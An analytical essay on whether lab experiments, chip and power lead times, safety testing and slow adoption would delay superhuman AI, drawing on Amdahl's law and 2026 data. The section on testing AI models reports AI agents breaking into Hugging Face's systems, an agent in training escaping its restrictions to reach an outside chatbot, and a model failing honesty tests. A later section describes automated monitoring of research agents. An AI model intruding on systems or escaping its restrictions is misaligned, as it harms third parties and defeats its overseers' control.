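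Yudkowsky accepts that building better instruments takes much longer than rewriting a program, and compares this delay to one in the first nuclear reactor. When a uranium atom splits, it releases most of its neutrons at once, but about 0.6% come later. With both kinds, each generation of neutrons in the reactor was 1.0006 times as large as the one before, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Without the late neutrons, the ratio would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so it could grow only as fast as they arrived. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced a ratio of 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

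So delaying 0.6% of the neutrons made growth about 1,200 times slower, but only because the reaction could not sustain itself without those neutrons. Similarly, if every improvement to an AI system needs a slow trial, Amdahl's law applies and the trials set the pace. But if the system can keep improving through quick changes alone, the slow trials no longer hold it back. We can't use Amdahl's law to tell which case holds, because it applies only if every cycle includes the slow steps.

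Sotala's reply to the need for experiments depends on the second possibility. An AI system could begin with fields that need little contact with the outside world, such as mathematics and software security, and might gain enough ability from them alone. It could put off particle physics, where there is no "Moore's law" for accelerators, according to a reader of *Think Twice* on LessWrong. But quick tests would still have to show reliably which changes make the system better at slow, difficult work. Otherwise, it would mainly get better at passing quick tests.

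### How much faster would discovery be?

Kelly concedes that a superhuman AI would speed up science. He hopes discovery will be "significantly accelerated", and expects the AI to ask questions that no human would. According to the supplement, even a civilisation of brilliant, very fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for results, but this is a much weaker constraint than people suppose. The two sides therefore disagree about how much waiting would remain after a superhuman mind had done everything it could to avoid it.

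Amdahl's law gives the greatest possible speed-up for each answer, here for the 12-week cycle with everything except the unavoidable waiting reduced to nothing:

| Unavoidable waiting per cycle | Greatest possible speed-up | Time for a five-year project |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 2 times | 2.5 years |
| 8 days | 10 times | 6 months |
| 20 hours | 100 times | 18 days |
| 2 hours | 1,000 times | 2 days |

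Kelly can rule out a transformation within days if each cycle includes just a day or so of unavoidable waiting, which is a modest assumption for work on living cells. Slow trials give much weaker support to the claim that superhuman AI is many decades away. In the example, 20 cycles take less than five years even if thinking never gets any faster. A 50-year delay would require more than 200 such cycles in a row, or cycles that last years. Neither Kelly nor his critics estimate how many cycles are left or how long each must take.

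## How long do building, validation and adoption take?

Nobody knows how many rounds of testing separate today's AI from a superhuman machine, but people have measured how long many of the slow steps take. Some are building work, such as making chips or connecting data centres to the grid. Others are validation, which tests whether a product works and is safe, or adoption, in which people start using the product and rearrange their work around it.

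A step delays the arrival of a superhuman system only if the company building the system has to wait for that step to finish. Otherwise, the step delays only the system's effects on the rest of the world.

| Step | Typical time | What sets the time | Could AI shorten it? | What it postpones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a chip, up to the first samples | 2–3 years | Design work, checking, waiting for test wafers | Yes, the design and checking | Arrival |
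| Processing a wafer | 3–5 months | Layers made one after another, queues for machines | A little, with better scheduling | Arrival |
| Expanding a chip factory | 2 years | Delivery and installation of machines | Somewhat | Arrival |
| Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years | Permits, construction, machines | Somewhat, more with capable robots | Arrival |
| Building a data centre | 1–2 years | Construction, equipment | Somewhat | Arrival |
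| Getting grid power in the US | 4 years | Queues, studies, new lines and transformers | Yes for the studies, hardly for the rest | Arrival |
| Making an AI model safe enough to train or release | Days to months | How fast the company finds and fixes faults, and how cautious it is | Yes, AI can do much of the testing | Arrival or effects |
| Testing a drug in people | 2–7 years | How fast the disease develops, number of patients | Partly, through fewer failed drugs | Effects |
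| Developing and proving a driverless taxi | 11 years for the first public service | Software, rarity of serious crashes | Yes, with simulation and larger fleets | Effects |
| Reorganising work around a new technology | Years to decades | Old equipment, habits, management | Partly | Mostly effects |

The building steps delay arrival only if the system needs more computing than companies already have or will get from projects under way.

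### Making chips

Engineers usually spend two to three years on a leading AI chip before the first samples come back from the factory. Much of that time goes into checking the design by simulation, because a mistake in the silicon delays the chip by months. In a 2024 survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, only 14% of chip projects succeeded at the first attempt. AI could help a lot here, because the work is done on computers and each mistake it catches avoids another manufacturing run.

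Manufacturing the chips is harder to speed up. A factory makes many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and builds up their circuits in layers. An advanced chip can need 80 or more layers, each taking a day or more, and the factory has to finish one layer before starting the next. Wafers spend much of that time waiting for machines, so a factory can finish a few urgent ones much sooner by letting them skip the queue. It can't do this for every wafer, because they would then have to wait for one another.

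To make more chips, manufacturers need more machines and eventually more factories. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major factory upgrade takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months waiting for equipment, most of which comes from the Dutch company ASML. A new cutting-edge factory takes four to five years, including roughly three years of construction plus time for permits and preparation.

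Memory chips are a clear current example of how these waits limit supply. AI processors need large amounts of fast memory, and manufacturers cannot make enough of it. SK Hynix, one of the largest producers, expects the shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). The company blames the difficulty of the most advanced processes and the long time it takes to build new plants (TechRadar, *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix*, 2026).

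SK Hynix has an obvious interest in telling investors that demand will exceed supply. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes investors who worry that supply will exceed demand. Either could happen because producers have to commit money years before they know what demand will be.

In June 2026, SK Hynix brought forward the timeline for its cluster of factories at Yongin, South Korea, by 12 years (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). Faster construction alone could not save that much time, so most of the original schedule was presumably a decision to spread out the investment, which a company can reverse as soon as it expects enough customers. The time needed to build each factory is much harder to cut, and SK Hynix warned that even the faster schedule would not meet projected demand.

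### Getting power

In most of the United States, the shell of a data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, but the average wait for power is four years, according to JLL figures cited in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026). JLL is a property firm. Power stations completed in the first half of 2026 took a median of 4.8 years from joining the connection queue to starting commercial operation, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). New transmission lines in advanced economies take four to eight years, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA).

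The largest AI companies move much faster than these averages. The sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power, enough for about a million American homes. Some of those times were projections. Elon Musk's xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI counts from the first visible land clearing or construction, which leaves out the search for a site and any earlier wait for power. Rich companies can also choose places with spare electricity or generate their own, though the second option is more limited. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's 2026 findings, reports that developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site generation for data centres but have only 5.6 gigawatts under construction. A new gas turbine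 takes about five years to arrive.

Political decisions can add to the wait without warning. Walton (2026) reports in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* that by August 2026 companies had asked to connect an estimated 474 gigawatts to the Texas grid. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres in the queue and paused connections for some of the large ones until the audit was complete.

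ERCOT, the grid operator, had planned to check whether each project was ready to build while studying how much electricity the project could receive. The audit forced ERCOT to finish the checks before starting the study, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). ERCOT had reason to check, because requests for the 362 projects it provisionally accepted for the study totaled 191.8 gigawatts, about twice the state's record demand, and Texas can't supply them all any time soon.

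In November, state regulators resumed work on environmental permits for data centres, and ERCOT planned to present its full findings on 10 December, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The permits cover air pollution and stormwater, not grid connections. Abbott has lost his bid for re-election. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that his successor, Gina Hinojosa, promised an immediate moratorium on data centres until lawmakers could write stricter rules. AI might complete ERCOT's study far sooner, but Texans would still have to decide whether they want the data centres.

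### Long waits and steady growth

Long lead times are compatible with fast growth if people order far enough ahead. Nvidia's engineers work on several generations of AI chips at once, so the company can aim to release new ones every year even though each takes longer than that to design. Data centre projects overlap in the same way. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record computing capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, despite the queues.

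Lead times limit growth more when demand jumps suddenly than when it rises predictably. Suppose data centres take two years to build, and companies have ordered enough of them to double their computing every year. In 2027, a breakthrough makes it worth having 16 times as much computing as they own. Even if they order the extra data centres that day, their computing will only double each year until 2029. Building delays are therefore a better argument against a sudden explosion than against continued exponential growth.

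Epoch AI's essay on lead times argues that they will slow ordinary growth too, because investors want to see a return on one round of spending before they pay for a much larger one. It estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. On that assumption, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035, whereas the simple trend points to 2030. The essay acknowledges that the effect could be smaller.

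Investors have so far been less patient than this model assumes, yet the supply chain has still held them back. According to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), five technology companies now invest more, largely in data centres, than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas. But the agency has kept its central forecast of data centres' electricity demand in 2030 close to the one it made in 2025, because of bottlenecks in energy and technology supply. It still expects demand to double by 2030 despite these bottlenecks, according to its *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

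### Waiting for patients and accidents

New drugs go through three phases of trials in people before regulators consider approving them. The US Food and Drug Administration gives these typical figures:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: safety and dose | 20–100 | Several months | 70% |
| 2: side effects and early signs of benefit | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 33% |
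| 3: proof of benefit | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 25–30% |

About 6% of drugs pass all three phases, based on multiplying the shares that pass each one. If 24% of AI-designed drugs succeeded, companies would need about a quarter as many first-phase trials for each success, but each successful drug would take just as long to test.

Some trials can also go faster with more people. Suppose a vaccine trial needs 150 infections to give a clear answer, and 1% of participants catch the disease each year. The trial would take three years with 5,000 participants but only one with 15,000. In 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech took less than eight months to get from the first injection of their Covid vaccine to its first authorisation. They ran trial phases together and enrolled about 44,000 people in the main trial. The final analysis needed only 170 infections, which occurred quickly because of the pandemic.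 Adding participants would not speed up a drug trial in the same way if the disease it aimed to prevent took ten years to develop.

Driverless cars have a similar problem because fatal crashes are rare. Kalra and Paddock, in the RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety* (2016), started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of no deaths in *N* million miles is

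e^(−0.0109 N)

This falls to 5% when *N* is 275. So a fleet has to drive 275 million miles without a death before anyone can be 95% confident that it is safer than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years, while 3,000 cars would take five months. Strictly, the count starts again whenever engineers make a major change to the software.

Google began its driverless car project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. By early 2020, its cars had driven only about 20 million miles on public roads. Waymo launched the service before meeting RAND's standard of proof. It relied partly on simulation and on minor collisions, which are common enough to give evidence much sooner. Most of the 11 years went into making the cars drive well, so they are a poor measure of how long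 the final proof took.

Drug trials and road tests delay only the effects of a superhuman AI, because training one doesn't require finishing them.

### Testing AI models in 2026

Testing can delay the development of AI itself, as it did in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI restricted how its models could run code and use the internet, and for two weeks it paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* covers the company's biggest planned run of this kind, which did not restart until 28 August. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but said that the training pause had not halted all research.

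On 20 September, OpenAI found that an agent in training had escaped its restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It resumed training eleven days later, on 1 October, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* describes the main new safeguard, training these models without internet access.

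OpenAI also cancelled its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed internal tests of safety and alignment, including honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). It released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*). Customers therefore waited two to seven weeks longer than planned.

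These delays are much shorter than a drug trial. Eleven days is less than a tenth of the four months that the time horizon of leading models has recently taken to double. OpenAI could move quickly because it did not need a regulator's permission to resume, and because AI agents did much of the checking. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that gave models limited access to the internet. They may not have found everything, since two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

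Future pauses could last longer, since testers have to rule out more kinds of harm as models become more capable. But a training pause at one company would delay the first superhuman system only if that company would otherwise have built it first, or if its rivals paused too. Cancelling a release would delay that system less than pausing training would, because a company can keep using an unreleased model in its own research.

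### From electric motors to AI agents

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes the best-known case of slow adoption, the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share did not pass half until around 1920. The large gains in productivity came in the 1920s.

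Steam-powered factories had one big engine, which turned a long shaft that drove all the machines through belts. At first, many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and left the rest alone, which saved little. The bigger gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, and builders could put up lighter, single-storey factories. But this required a new building, so owners whose old one still worked had good reason to wait.

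Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to follow a similar path. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes four stages: the invention of a method, the development of useful products, people's first use of those products, and the slower changes that organisations make around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades. In slides on the work, Narayanan illustrates the first three stages with language models, an AI code editor and individuals who use AI to create simple apps. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, he and Kapoor restate the thesis and argue that benefits and risks come from deploying AI, not from developing it, and that this would hold even if AI learned to improve itself.

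Recent figures show steady adoption by firms. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). How long the share will take to reach half depends on the shape of the curve:

| If the share keeps | Half of US firms use AI after another |
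|---|---|
| adding 4 points every eight months | 4.7 years |
| following an S-curve with a ceiling of 100% | 3.4 years |
| growing by the same percentage | 2.7 years |

Two readings are weak evidence for any of these three figures, but all are far shorter than the four decades that electric motors took. Using AI at all is also much easier than rebuilding a business around it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were using AI agents on a large scale, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. This lag is consistent with David's account, but also with the simpler explanation that many of the agents don't yet save much money. The survey cannot distinguish between the two.

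ChatGPT is the obvious counterexample to the claim that adoption is slow. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and by one estimate it had 100 million monthly users two months later. People could use it on the phones and computers they already owned, without rebuilding anything. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that counting users exaggerates the change. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Many people can therefore start using a tool quickly even if the way they work changes slowly.

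### Does the builder have to wait for the public?

AI companies can use their own models long before other firms have worked out what to do with them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents at OpenAI already handle some of the troubleshooting that internal support teams used to do. When the agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those tasks still needed at least one human intervention. So even OpenAI has some adapting to do, but it can use its agents without waiting for hospitals or insurers to adapt.

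*Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, traces much of the disagreement to this point. It compares Narayanan and Kapoor's view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence largely inside its own laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think researchers learn from products in use, so slow adoption would also hold back invention.

Each side is probably right about different skills. An AI company can observe in its own offices how well an AI does programming and AI research, the skills needed to build the next model. It can't as easily find out whether an AI gives good advice to a hospital manager or a diplomat. Slow adoption is therefore a weak reason to expect a delay in reaching a superhuman AI researcher, but a better reason to expect a delay before one system outperforms the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

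Slow adoption could also delay the arrival of machines that surpass human intelligence by leaving AI companies less money for chips. They pay for these with revenue from customers and money from investors who expect more customers. If businesses keep adopting agents without becoming more profitable, some will cut back, and AI companies will order fewer data centres.

### Could AI and robots build faster?

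Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought think physical production could eventually speed up enormously. Their paper *The industrial explosion* (2025) describes three stages. AI would first direct human workers. Robots would then take over the physical work, including building more robots and factories. In the last stage, nanotechnology would do the manufacturing, and the amount of physical labour could double within days.

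AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that physical output in a fully automated economy would double roughly every year, compared with every few decades now. The estimate is based on input-output tables, the US government's record of what each industry buys from every other.

Construction time slows this kind of growth just as a delay slows Kurzweil's model of computing. Suppose an economy would double every year if new factories started work immediately. If each factory instead took five years to build, as a new chip factory can, the economy would double about every three years. That would still be extraordinarily fast for an economy, but a robot workforce would need much shorter construction times to come close to doubling in days.

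The early growth of the robot workforce may be even slower. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, point out that robots are physical objects, and that making them in large numbers requires first building factories and supplying components.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly. In *The industrial explosion*, they guess that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, more slowly than the technologies behind AI, and they note that robots take longer to make more robots than AI takes to make smarter AI. Their argument is therefore mainly a reason to expect the effects of superhuman AI to follow sooner after it arrives. Only the first stage, in which AI directs human workers, could plausibly begin early enough to speed up construction of the data centres and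 chip factories that the first superhuman system might depend on.

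## When AI speeds up coding and research tasks, how much faster does the whole project go?

AI companies can use AI in their own research long before robots can build their factories. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's new code. Some programming steps now go several times faster, but studies that also measure finished work find much smaller gains. Programmers who adopted AI tools saved almost three times as many code changes but released only 30% more software. In August 2026, Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research.

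### Do programmers finish their tasks sooner?

In a randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The 16 developers did 246 tasks in mature projects that they had worked on for five years on average, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor Pro. The developers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

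Those tools are long out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the keenest users stayed out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of developers held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who did other work while an agent was running found it hard to report how long a task had taken.

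Surveys are easier to run than trials, but the first trial shows how wrong people can be about their own speed. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates put the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times what it would be without AI. Respondents also thought AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people, so both results could be right. But METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, probably because they remembered the trial.

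Even an accurate estimate of the speedup would exceed the gain in value, because people who work faster take on less valuable tasks they would once have skipped. Suppose a programmer used to finish one task a day and now finishes three. If each of the two extra tasks is worth a quarter as much as the original, she works three times as fast but produces only 1.5 times as much value.

### A company that tried to double its output

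*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that paid for unlimited use of AI tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and merging it adds the change to the shared code, usually after a colleague reviews it. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

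The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. This increase includes the effects of changes that affected everyone at the company, whether or not they used AI. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, relative to colleagues in the same months. Their preferred estimate is a gain of 46%. Two other methods, which compare AI users only with people who had not started yet, give gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues consider these estimates too low because the methods treat the steep rise of early 2026 as a company-wide change over time, not as an effect of AI.

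The developers produced more code, rather than just splitting the same work into smaller pieces, as a public target can tempt people to do. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The study did not measure what the additional code was worth to customers.

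The reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. If each reviewer had kept to the old workload and the company had still insisted on reviewing the same share of changes, the number of pull requests could have grown only 1.5-fold too. Instead, the load on each reviewer doubled, and AI took over much of the reviewing:

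| Share of pull requests | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote comments | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

So the company removed part of its bottleneck by accepting less human checking. Engineers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which suggests that quality did not fall sharply. But some faults take longer to appear, and code that nobody has read closely may be harder to change later.

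Few organisations seem to have gone this far. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers pull requests at 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no signs of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The review rate for changes that did show signs was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared after adjusting for each contributor's output, so a few very prolific people probably account for it. Among "fleet operators", presumably developers who run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% before coding agents existed, so AI explains only part of the difference between them and other contributors.

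At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. This helps reconcile the company's gains with the slowdown in METR's first trial, which used mature projects. AI companies work mostly on recent code, so the 44% figure is probably the better guide to their gains.

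### From lines of code to finished software

Merging a change is still some way from finishing a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Their data cover three generations of AI tools. The earliest ones complete a line as the programmer types it, later agents edit code alongside her, and the newest agents take a task and work on it alone. Demirer and colleagues matched each new user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The gains shrink at almost every stage on the way to a finished product:

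| Measure of output | Multiple after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Amdahl's law, the formula for how much a whole process speeds up when only part of it does, gives a rough idea of why. Suppose AI made writing code 17.3 times as fast and left everything else alone. Releases would then rise 1.3-fold if writing code had taken up 24% of the work:

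1 / (0.76 + 0.24/17.3) = 1.3

Even instant coding would raise releases only 1.32-fold in that case, so nearly all the possible gain has already happened. But AI tends to write long code, so the number of commits may be a better measure of coding speed. That measure gives a 2.8-fold speed-up, which implies that coding was 36% of the work and that releases could rise at most 1.56-fold, leaving room for further gains. Both estimates assume that a release contains as much work as before.

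Demirer and colleagues use a more flexible model, in which extra code can partly make up for a shortage of human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily it can do so. At an elasticity of zero, extra code is useless without more human effort, and at any value below one, even unlimited code produces a limited gain. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25. If code and human effort matter equally to begin with, this gives

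output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

where all three quantities start at 1. Doubling the code then raises output by 21%, and an infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

The number of releases may understate progress, since a team that publishes a new version every month can put more into each one without publishing more often. Demirer and colleagues also measured how much people used new software in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. A growing share of new apps found almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data can't separate these explanations. The need for consumers to discover an app limits a company that sells apps, but not an AI company that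 writes software for its own researchers.

The share of code that AI writes is an even worse guide to speed. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written functions, the small building blocks of software, in the work of 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised developers' output by only 3.6%. Developers would have written most of that code anyway, and the time they save by not typing it may go to explaining the task to the AI and checking the result. The gain is probably larger now, because the study appeared in January 2026, too early to include the most capable agents.

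### What do AI companies report about their own research?

Anthropic has published figures for several levels of its own work, and they differ as widely as the ones from GitHub. Most come from its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The figure for research as a whole comes from its August 2026 risk report, as described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

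| What Anthropic assessed | Gain |
|---|---|
| Speed of a small training program after Claude rewrote it, April 2026 | about 52-fold |
| Code merged per engineer per day, spring 2026 compared with 2024 | 8-fold |
| Researchers' estimates of their own output, March 2026 | about 4-fold |
| Speed of its AI research as a whole, August 2026 | not yet twofold |

The 52-fold figure measures how much faster a program runs, not how much faster research goes. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The two results show how quickly Claude has improved at this kind of work, but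 the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the code was at the start, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speed-up of real training runs.

Anthropic also calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Some of the new code also goes into jobs that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not bring the next model four years closer, because Anthropic would hardly have spent four years of an engineer's time on them.

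The fourfold figure comes from a poll of 130 research staff, and Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR had already questioned the company's use of staff surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cites research showing that people answer such questions unreliably. METR also thought the report overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

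The statement that research is not yet twice as fast matters most for forecasts of superhuman AI, because it covers the whole process. It is also the hardest to check, since no one can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved in 2026 without AI. The company has to rely on its own judgement.

In September, Anthropic introduced an index of the share of its research that AI does. It uses Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude did 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development at this level in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

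Anthropic based the index on about 15,000 tasks sampled from internal records, Slack messages and other documents from July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model chose the level. Claude therefore graded its own contribution, and a systematic error in its judgement could affect the whole index.

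Even a perfectly accurate index would not measure the speed of research. If the 26% is also a share of working time, which is uncertain, and Claude does that share instantly, Amdahl's law implies that the work as a whole would go at most 1.35 times as fast if nothing else changed. To double the overall speed, the other 74% would also have to go about 1.5 times as fast. The index's rapid rise is therefore compatible with Anthropic's judgement that its research has not yet doubled in speed.

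OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and often have to step in during tasks that last several hours. If an agent gets stuck at midnight and its supervisor returns at nine, the project loses nine hours, no matter how fast the agent works. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, although Epoch's capability index kept rising at its usual rate.

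AI can become able to do more tasks without speeding up a project much, because the speedup depends on how much of the project's time those tasks used to take. A model that learns to do eight-hour programming tasks saves little time if most of the delay comes from waiting for a training run or deciding what to try next.

### Is the gap only a delay?

Organisations may need more time to adapt, as factories did with electric motors. At the company He and colleagues studied, a developer's output rose by only about 12% at first, but it reached 1.5 times the old level after three months with AI and twice the old level after nine. A study that stopped after a few weeks would have missed most of the gain, and today's figures for whole projects may miss most of it too.

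However, models improved during those nine months, and developers also used them much more. Monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose 20-fold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. He and his colleagues tried to separate the effect of better models from the effect of longer use, but could not. When they tested for a jump in August 2025, when no new model was released, they found one as large as those after real releases. If heavier spending produced most of the gain, waiting longer would not by itself increase it.

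AI can also speed up some of the steps that now hold projects back. Anthropic has found that human code review has become a bottleneck, which it describes as a sign of Amdahl's law. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code. Skilled engineers had missed all the bugs behind earlier failures of the Claude website. In a test on past changes, the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of them.

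Anthropic supervises its research agents in a similar way. According to Raj, about 30,000 of them run at any moment on its most-used internal platform. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for closer examination and pass only about 50 to people. Reading all the flagged transcripts would take a large staff, so the company can run this many agents only by trusting its monitors.

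Deciding what to work on may be harder to hand over to AI. Anthropic picked 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked models to suggest the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. The best model five months earlier scored 51%. But when Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time. So an AI that always followed its own judgement might correct many human mistakes but also overturn many good decisions.

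Agents do best when people can specify the goal exactly. In another Anthropic experiment, agents looked for a way to let a weak AI model train a stronger one. Anthropic scored each attempt by how much of the gap it closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time and cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and devised the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

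In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research without such a clear score. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents' results would be rejected. When a result is rejected, the time saved on engineering is of little use, because someone still has to find out what went wrong and redo the research.

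## Does the need for computing to run experiments slow automated AI research?

AI research complicates both sides' arguments. Its experiments don't require waiting for cells to age, as Kelly's example does, but they need chips, which AI companies are always short of. A machine that thought of 10,000 promising ideas overnight could test only a few of them the next day. It would also need some of the same chips to run, leaving fewer for experiments.

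Automated research could go very fast on existing chips if thinking can replace much of the computing used to try out research ideas. Otherwise, research can speed up only about as fast as companies get more chips.

### Where the computing goes

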